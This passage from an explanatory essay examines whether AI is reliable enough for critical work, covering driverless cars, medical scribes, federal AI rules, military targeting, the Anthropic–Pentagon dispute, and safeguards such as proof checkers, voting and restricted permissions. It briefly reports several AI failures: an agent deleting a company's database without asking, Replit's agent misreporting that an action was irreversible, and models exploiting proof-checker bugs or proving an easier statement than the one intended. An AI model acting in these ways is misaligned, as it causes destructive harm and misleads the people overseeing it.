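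A better objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober and attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If such drivers had only half as many serious crashes as the average, the comparison would be 29 crashes to Waymo's three, a reduction of about 90%.

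Some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The cities in the comparison also get little snow. These are good reasons not to assume the same results on a mountain road in winter, but they hardly weaken the finding for the streets where the cars drive.

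Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, and the company benefits from the result. But federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. This makes the analysis much better evidence than a supplier's general assurance that its AI is reliable.

#### What made the record possible

Waymo builds its system only for driving, whereas most business agents run on general-purpose models. City streets are unpredictable, but a car has few possible actions, mainly steering, braking and accelerating, and Waymo chooses where its cars may go. An office agent with access to email, files and payments can fail in many more ways.

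The company can also measure success. Crashes are usually obvious, and decades of police records show how often human drivers have them. Few employers know how many invoices their clerks get wrong or how many contracts their lawyers misread, so they would struggle to show that an AI agent was better. Because every mile repeats much the same task, a fleet also collects evidence quickly. Waymo's cars average one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, a rate that a few thousand test drives could not have established.

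A driverless car can also fail fairly safely. If it can't work out what to do, it can usually slow down and stop. A stopped car can block an ambulance, but stopping is far better than guessing while driving at speed. The agent at PocketOS could have stopped and asked for help just as easily, but nothing in the system forced it to.

Crash statistics only become available after cars are on the road, so Waymo decides when to start by using a safety case, which is a formal argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It then expands in stages. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run cars without a specialist behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first with only its employees as passengers. In Houston it began with people from a waiting list in February and opened to everyone in August, after more than 100,000 people from the list had used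 the service.

Waymo shows that AI can be reliable enough for critical work. That is consistent with Droege's claim, which is only that AI is *often* too unreliable. His company's first business was labelling images for developers of self-driving cars, so he presumably knows how much work it took to make them reliable.

### AI notes that doctors have to check

Doctors can't yet rely on AI the way Waymo's passengers do. When an AI scribe writes up a consultation, the doctor is expected to read and correct the note before it enters the patient's record.

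*One note in three* found errors in 28% of AI scribes' notes under its stricter review standard. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have five or six notes to correct, and would have to read all 20 to find them. The scribe may still save time, because reading a note is quicker than writing one. But if the doctor misses a wrong dose, it stays in the record, and another doctor may prescribe from it months later.

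## Government and military use

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, has AI tools that help its staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. A missed tumour does as much harm there as in a private hospital, but the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets minimum rules for how much checking such tools need at federal agencies.

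### What agencies must do before they use AI

In April 2025, OMB's director issued the current rules as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum applies its strictest requirements only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, a person's civil rights, health or access to housing, or on critical infrastructure. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and controlling vehicles that could seriously injure someone. Most of these uses would also be mission-critical in Droege's sense.

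Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system against the results it expects in real use and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk.

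Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators and make sure they oversee it properly. Where feasible, it has to include a fail-safe that limits the harm from a malfunction. People affected by a decision should be able to get a human review and appeal, when appropriate. If the system performs poorly, the agency has to stop using it until it fixes the problem. If the agency can't reduce the risk adequately, it has to stop using the system permanently.

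The memorandum sets no maximum error rate. This is reasonable, because no single rate could suit both a benefits office and a cancer clinic. The comparison with the existing process is also appropriate. But without a limit, an agency could follow every step and still use a system that is wrong 10% of the time, if an official was willing to sign.

The requirements have exceptions for small pilot projects, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or hinder critical operations. An agency will find it easiest to argue that testing would hinder critical operations where the work is most critical, which is also where an untested system could do the most harm.

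### How agencies applied the rules

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI in question. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results from 28 agencies. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs said its 90 high-impact uses in operation complied, and it had withdrawn or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its published list showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published updated lists.

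Some agencies instead reclassified some of their AI uses. The Department of Energy decided that two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot tools, were no longer high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements for high-impact AI. This may have been correct, since a general office assistant is seldom used to make decisions about people's rights.

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They classed 12% of these, or roughly 430, as high-impact. They decided that another 110 were not high-impact despite being on the list of uses presumed to be, often because the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this test is "extremely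 narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, said it would be much easier to judge whether AI was part of the decision at all.

On 27 August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies on using AI to screen job applicants, and its advice still applied M-25-21. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that, under this advice, using an AI summary of an application is high-impact if an official approves the summary without looking further, but not if the official reads the application itself and reaches her own decision.

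The distinction makes sense in principle, because an official who checks the application can catch the AI's mistakes. But an official with 300 applications to get through may start relying on the summaries instead, especially if she comes to trust them too much, and nobody would change the label. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, raised the related concern that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact.

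The lists of AI uses are better evidence that agencies completed paperwork than that their systems are reliable. An entry may show that an agency tested a system, but readers need the test results to know how often the system was wrong.

### New York's business chatbot

M-25-21 doesn't bind cities, and New York's chatbot would have benefited from more testing. The city launched it in 2023 to answer questions from small businesses, as part of MyCity, a project meant to simplify access to public services. In 2024, reporters from the news outlets The Markup and The City found that it gave unlawful advice. Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot* reports that it told landlords how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

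New York City left its chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, on Air Canada's false promise of a bereavement refund. "That can't happen to government," Kim said in a panel discussion, because a government must not lose that kind of trust "even one time". His standard is as strict as Droege's demand for applications that work every single time, and the chatbot fell far short of it.

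The chatbot probably had to be very accurate, though not perfect, to be worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer saves a business owner $5 of time, and a wrong one leads on average to $1,000 in fines and lost wages. The chatbot would then break even at an error rate of about 0.5%. Much of the loss also falls on tenants and workers who never used the chatbot and had no chance to doubt its answer.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and decided to end it. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), he put its cost at about half a million dollars, and the city had not yet set a date for taking it down. The city had spent $100 million on MyCity, the larger project that included the chatbot, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* judged that project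 to be poorly managed. City & State New York's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that Mamdani's own government has since begun to embrace AI.

Federal-style testing would probably have caught the advice on vouchers and tips, since these are obvious topics for a landlord or restaurant owner to ask about. But a federal agency with a similar chatbot might not have had to do that testing, because it could argue that the chatbot only gave information and was not the principal basis for any agency decision.

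### What an error does in military work

M-25-21 also leaves out national security systems, which have separate rules. The US military uses AI for work as different as office paperwork and air defence, so "military AI" is too broad a category to call reliable or unreliable. It is more useful to separate the uses by what happens after a mistake:

| Use | What a mistake can do | What can still prevent the harm |
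|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and logistics | Send a wrong form or the wrong spare part | Staff correct the record or reorder |
| Planning | Produce a plan that looks sound but cannot work | Planners check the assumptions and rehearse it |
| Intelligence analysis | Give a false picture that affects many later decisions | Analysts go back to the original reports |
| Choosing targets | Point a strike at the wrong people or building | A person verifies the target before approving it |
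| Weapons that select and engage targets themselves | Attack the wrong people or building | Built-in limits, or an operator who halts the weapon in time |

Errors lower in the table generally do more harm and leave less time for correction. However, a logistics system that sends the wrong ammunition to a unit under attack could cause more deaths than a bad paragraph in an intelligence report.

A mistake in one use of AI can also carry over into another. An AI summary might wrongly describe a building as a command post, and a second system might then add the building to a list of possible targets. If the planner, the lawyer and the commander all rely on the same summary, their three approvals amount to little more than one check.

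Software work that looks harmless can also lead to serious harm, because a coding mistake can end up in a weapon or a communications network. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified. People must review and approve any change AI makes to functions critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Pentagon officials therefore seem to share part of Droege's view. They think AI is worth using for mission-critical software, citing a significant gain in speed and quality in the same instruction, but they don't trust its output without review.

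Military targeting is moving towards less human involvement. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Under current practice, a person initiates each action. The revised doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and it says future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

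If people move from approving each of a system's actions to only monitoring them, the system needs a much lower error rate. An action that a busy person overlooks does not happen if it needs approval, so the lapse is harmless, but it goes ahead if the person is only monitoring, possibly with fatal results.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future.

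### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as a homing missile does. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition.

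The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as an official explained to Breaking Defense when the Pentagon last revised it.

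To meet the reliability requirements, developers must verify the weapon's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or ask an operator for further instructions. Later software changes require new testing, which matters for AI models because an update can alter behaviour that earlier tests covered.

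Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the forces use them. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as those that protect a ship or base against a sudden mass attack while an operator supervises. That exception is sensible, since incoming missiles may leave no time for a person to approve each shot, and they are usually easier to recognise than a fighter in a crowded street. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

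Like the civil rules, the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, whereas aviation regulators set a limit for each level of severity. It would also be hard to prove that a system met such a limit, because this would take hundreds of trials without a failure, and a real enemy may behave differently from the one in the trials.

Software that recommends targets fits awkwardly into the definitions of autonomous weapons. If AI proposes a target and a person approves it, the person has formally selected the target, even if the approval took five seconds. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an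 Overhaul* argues for a smaller change, tightening the existing definitions, because people use the same terms for very different systems.

#### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there are no clear public reports that the Pentagon has issued the new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, generally pushes for faster adoption of AI but also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", which is close to engineers' traditional definition.

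Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved some in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and its planners want it to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is supposed to bring together the military's scattered drone projects. Many drones have a human pilot, so the plan does not by itself mean that weapons will choose their own targets.

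Hegseth has also tried to shorten safety reviews. His 28 September memorandum on drone defences gives lawyers ten days to review a weapon once they have the necessary information, and stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a change creates new risk. It requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

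Waiting also carries risk, because a base without a working defence may lose people to a drone that an imperfect system would have shot down. That is a good argument for using a system whose failure rate is known and tolerable, and for interim approvals while testing continues. It is a weaker argument when nobody has measured the failure rate, because the risk of waiting can't be compared with the risk of using the system.

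### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known argument about whether AI is reliable enough for war began as a contract dispute. Anthropic's Claude was already running on the US government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical for national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons could not exercise the judgement that trained soldiers show, and that they needed guardrails that did not yet exist. Anthropic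 had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied on social media that Amodei was a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to personally control the US military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The administration later formalized its position in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring interpret this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum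 Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

#### Reliability and permission

Amodei's statement combines an argument about reliability with an argument about which uses a supplier should permit. If Claude had passed every test of reliability, most of his objection to autonomous weapons would disappear, and Anthropic might well agree to supply Claude for them. His objection to mass surveillance would be at least as strong, because he considers it incompatible with democratic values and a more reliable system would be better at it.

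The Pentagon could likewise agree with Amodei about today's models and still reject his terms. It has its own procedure for deciding whether an autonomous weapon is fit for use, and a general may reasonably not want a supplier to make that decision in advance. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" is therefore not evidence that it considers Claude reliable enough to fire weapons. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI did not fire weapons.

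A supplier's refusal is also defensible. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails than its customers do, and companies, including Scale, often decline work they think their product can't do safely. A military that disagrees can buy from another supplier, as Amodei acknowledged.

#### Two kinds of failure

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).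 The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full court.

The Washington judges also used an argument about reliability, but in the Pentagon's favour. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and it had refused some requests from government users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

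Amodei feared a weapon that attacks when it should not, while the Pentagon feared one that does nothing when it should act. In both cases the weapon fails to perform as required, but the harm depends on how it is used. If a system that defends a ship against missiles does not fire, the whole crew could die. If a drone looking for fighters in a town does not fire, it usually just misses an opportunity, while a wrong attack may kill a family. A fair test of military AI would therefore have to report the rates of wrong attacks and failures to act separately.

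The judges had to decide whether the Pentagon had enough support for treating Anthropic as a risk under the law. They did not have to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon, so the ruling does not settle whether Amodei was right about reliability. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

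#### How much weight Amodei's view deserves

Droege's warning about unreliable AI helps Scale sell its services, but Amodei's risked losing Anthropic a large customer. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. People seldom exaggerate their own product's faults when it could cost them that much, so his statement is better evidence than a supplier's usual claims. His incentives were mixed, though, as Claude surged in popularity among consumers, according to TechCentral.ie.

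Amodei gave no failure rates either, and his claim covers only frontier models such as Claude. Weapons can also use software built for a single purpose. For example, a ship's gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles may be reliable enough for its job even if Amodei is right about Claude.

Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude extensively for "mission-critical applications", including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. This is still consistent with the claim that AI is *often* too unreliable for critical work, because in most of those uses a person can reject what Claude produces. Widespread use shows that officials found Claude useful, but it doesn't show how many of its mistakes they missed.

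### Scale's own military work

Scale's contracts are mostly for work in which AI informs people's decisions. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the Pentagon that buys commercial technology, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project to give military planners AI agents. The agents are meant to help staff draft possible courses of action and test them in simulations, at first in the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Later that year, Scale won an Army research and development contract worth about $99 million. It also reached an agreement with the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI across the Pentagon, to supply the department with Scale's tools for up to $100 million.

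Thunderforge's plans take effect only if a commander adopts them, so people have a chance to catch mistakes, though some are harder to spot than others. An officer will notice a plan that sends tanks across the sea, but may miss one that assumes ten days of fuel at a base that holds six. The main attraction of AI planning is speed, but if a staff uses all the time it saves to produce more plans, it will have no more time than before to check each one.

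These sales fit the milder version of the claim that Droege, then Scale's chief executive, gave to Semafor and Axios, as long as people check the plans. His anniversary essay sets a stricter standard, zero margin for error, which no planning system could meet. Scale would still need to show how often planners make mistakes with the system and without it.

### How much is secret

Outsiders have little chance of checking how reliable any military AI system is. OMB's count of 3,600 government uses of AI leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and M-25-21 exempts the Pentagon from listing its individual uses. The only public version of the targeting doctrine dates from 2018. Under NSPM-11, officials had 120 days, until early October, to prepare standard methods for testing national security AI. The order called for these at "appropriate classification levels", so some of them will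 probably stay secret.

Some secrecy is necessary. If the Pentagon announced that a targeting system confuses trucks with missile launchers in snow, an enemy would know when to move its launchers. This is a reason to hide the circumstances of failures, but it applies less to overall failure rates for routine work. The Pentagon could publish how often an AI tool makes mistakes in travel claims or orders for spare parts without helping an enemy.

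For weapons and targeting, auditors with security clearance could examine the detailed results and tell Congress whether a system met the Pentagon's standard for it. They would have to repeat the audit regularly. An enemy has good reason to find and create the conditions in which a system fails, so the failure rate in last year's exercises could be far lower than the rate in a real war.

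## How machine checks make an unreliable model more dependable

A system can be more reliable than the AI model inside it, just as an airliner can keep flying after a single part fails. Software around the model can block its mistakes or reduce the harm they cause, and Scale's promise to make AI dependable enough for critical work relies partly on such software. How much the software helps depends largely on whether it can detect a mistake without relying on the model that made it.

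### Proofs that a computer can check

In automatic verification, the model proposes an answer and a separate program accepts or rejects it. Ideally the program is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer. The model can then fail most of the time without doing harm, because wrong answers only waste computing time. A model that finds a correct proof in 1% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of finding at least one in about 460 attempts, and a sound checker will reject the incorrect ones.

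Mathematics has checkers that come very close to this ideal. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A user supplies a formal statement of the theorem and a proposed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel applies fixed logical rules, whereas an AI model works statistically. The kernel therefore doesn't share the model's tendency to accept an argument that merely looks right.

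On 16 October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by proving that a faster method exists for 3-SAT, and OpenAI had verified the proof in Lean by the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case.

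The Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than OpenAI's paper does, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The weaker limit still refutes the exponential time hypothesis, so Lean has checked the refutation but not the paper's exact running time.

### What the checker leaves open

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement is the one they intended. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology made this point about the 3-SAT result, although he expected the proof to survive review. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones warned engineers on a system-safety mailing list that a language model may replace a difficult question with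 an easier one and prove that instead.

Checking the statement is still far less work than reading the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the help of Claude. At 17 million lines of Lean, it is too long for anyone to read in full, but people can read the final statement and the definitions it uses. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later.

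A formal proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two differed in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But anyone who uses a step from the paper may be relying on something Lean never checked.

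Checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report, in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A second checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug. But Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda, according to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026). In September Lean FRO fixed three more kernel flaws that AI-assisted attacks had exposed.

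The security company Trail of Bits found a bug outside Lean's kernel and used it to make a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem look valid. But Lean's list of the proof's assumptions still showed that the proof relied on the compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) points out that Lean's official guidance explains how to validate proofs from outsiders.

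An accidental error is very unlikely to get past several independent checkers. They protect less well against a model that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes, because such a search could find bugs in the checkers as well as valid proofs. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the reviewers used several checkers, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof.

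### Work without a sound checker

Engineers have also used tools like Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, although Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that even experts find the work slow and error-prone. Most business and military decisions have no such checker, because nobody can state formally what a correct answer would be. A program can confirm that a loan application is complete, but not that the borrower will repay. It could catch a military plan that relies on more fuel than a base holds, provided the fuel records are right, but not one that misjudges the enemy.

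Some jobs are only partly easy to check. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could check that it visited every place, but proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of 85 years of processing on one computer. By June 2003, though, researchers had proved that a better route could save at most 69 units, which would probably be close enough for a haulage company. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer* (2026) recommends that practical planning systems report such limits along with the plan.

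Many automatic checks are useful but sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, only about 0.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 10% of the time, 31% are wrong, and retrying until an answer passes does not improve that figure. A weaker model therefore needs a better checker. Unreliable checks are one reason *FrontierMath Erdos*, a test that gives AI models unsolved mathematical problems, accepts only formal proofs.

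### Voting

Without a checker, a company can run the same task several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each run has an independent 10% chance of being wrong and every question has only two possible answers. A majority of three runs is wrong if exactly two runs are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%.

Voting therefore cuts the error rate by almost three quarters, at three times the running cost. It can do even better when there are more than two possible answers, because wrong runs may disagree and leave no majority. The system can then request help.

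The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. The invoice system that fails on every handwritten invoice will fail on all three attempts, so voting leaves its error rate at 10%. If a model always fails on 5% of tasks and its other errors are random, three votes reduce the error rate from 10% to only 5.8%, and more votes could never bring it below 5%.

Using different models helps only when they make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between more accurate models and slightly higher between models from the same company. This is a problem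 for critical uses because a buyer would naturally choose the most accurate models available.

A newer study found even more overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These were the results, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026):

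| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models is right | 98.4% |

The vote may have done poorly partly because weaker models outvoted the best one, which could happen even if their errors were unrelated. A sound checker could close the gap between 84.3% and 98.4%, because some model nearly always had the right answer, even when voting did not identify it.

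The same problem appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a truly unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong.

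Agreement between models can give false reassurance. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, each tended to choose it repeatedly. A company that treated agreement between the two suppliers' models as proof that an answer was right would have missed these errors, though the sample is too small to show how common they are.

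Voting is also harder for agents than for models that only answer questions. An agent cannot send three payments and then choose the best one, so the software has to collect three proposed payments and compare them before sending any.

### Declining to answer

Software can also release the model's answer only when some measure of confidence is above a threshold, and send other cases to a person or a slower process. The share of cases the system answers is called its coverage.

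Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. It has high confidence in 600 cases, of which six are wrong, medium confidence in 250, of which 24 are wrong, and low confidence in 150, of which 70 are wrong. Raising the threshold has this effect:

| Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| High and medium confidence | 85% | 30 | 3.5% |
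| High confidence only | 60% | 6 | 1% |

If the confidence levels were unrelated to correctness, each group would have an error rate of about 10%. Raising the threshold would then give people more work without changing the error rate among the released answers. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) therefore matters more here than how closely it matches the actual share of right answers (calibration).

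The example is somewhat favorable to AI. Its confidence levels would score about 0.80 on the measure of discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues use, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.76 on general questions and 0.72 in customer service.

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. In the earlier example, AI was worth using for emails if it made mistakes in fewer than 10% of them. The medium-confidence group only just qualifies, with an error rate of 9.6%, although the average for all answered cases is 3.5%. For payments, the break-even error rate was 0.2%, and using AI would lose money even in the high-confidence group.

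A company can check whether a model behaves the same way each time it does a task, instead of asking the model how confident it is. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents*, ran six models ten times each on 19 simulated office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. When an agent's choice and order of tools hardly varied between runs, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they varied more. Differences in the details the agent gave each tool, such as the wording of a search, did not predict mistakes.

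This signal needs no answer key, but consistent agents still got about one run in ten wrong. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4.1. The tools were simulated, so repeating a task was harmless, but in real use the company would have to make the repeated runs in a test copy of its systems. Yagubyan also found that ambiguous requests made agents less consistent, so asking the customer what they meant may be enough in some uncertain cases.

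A model can safely decline to make a decision only if the decision can wait. Aviation and nuclear engineers often design systems to enter a safe mode when uncertainty gets too high, and a driverless car can usually stop, but a system defending a ship from a missile cannot wait. Even where there is time, somebody has to be able to handle the cases the model declines, which are likely to be the hardest ones.

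### Limiting the damage

Voting and declining both fail when a model confidently makes the same mistake every time. Limits on what the system can do still work in that case, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the mistake beforehand. They don't change the model's error rate, but they reduce the average loss per error, so the company can tolerate more errors.

#### Narrow tasks and restricted permissions

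An agent that only drafts replies to customers doesn't need access to the payroll. When an agent's permissions are restricted, ordinary software checks each action it requests against a list of permitted actions and either carries it out or blocks it. A token restricted in this way would have saved PocketOS's database.

The method fails when the job requires a dangerous permission. For example, an agent that pays suppliers must be able to move money. The company can cap each payment and allow only approved accounts, but the agent could still pay the wrong approved supplier.

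#### Reversible actions

In the payments example, AI saved $2 on each payment, and a misdirected payment cost $1,000. At an error rate of 1%, the company lost an average of $8 per payment. Suppose the company holds every payment for a day and cancels nine out of ten misdirected ones at no extra cost. The average loss per error falls to $100, and the break-even error rate rises from 0.2% to 2%. With the same 1% error rate, the company now gains an average of $1 per payment.

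The delay achieves this only if somebody notices the errors in time. If the company cancels only half of the misdirected payments, it still loses $3 per payment. The people involved also need to know that they can undo the action, which Replit's agent wrongly denied.

#### Staged release

A company can use the AI on a small share of cases first and expand only if the results are good. This is most useful against faults that affect every case. In the earlier tax example, a fault that spoiled 10,000 returns would cost $2 billion, at $200,000 each. If the company first used the AI on 100 returns and found the fault before expanding, the loss would be $20 million.

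A small first stage will probably miss rare errors. If one return in 1,000 has a serious mistake, there is only about a 10% chance that the first 100 will include one. The stage also has to last long enough for mistakes to come to light. A tax error may take years to surface, so a firm that expands after a month without reported problems may be doing so before the tax authority has had time to find any.

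#### Tests after each update

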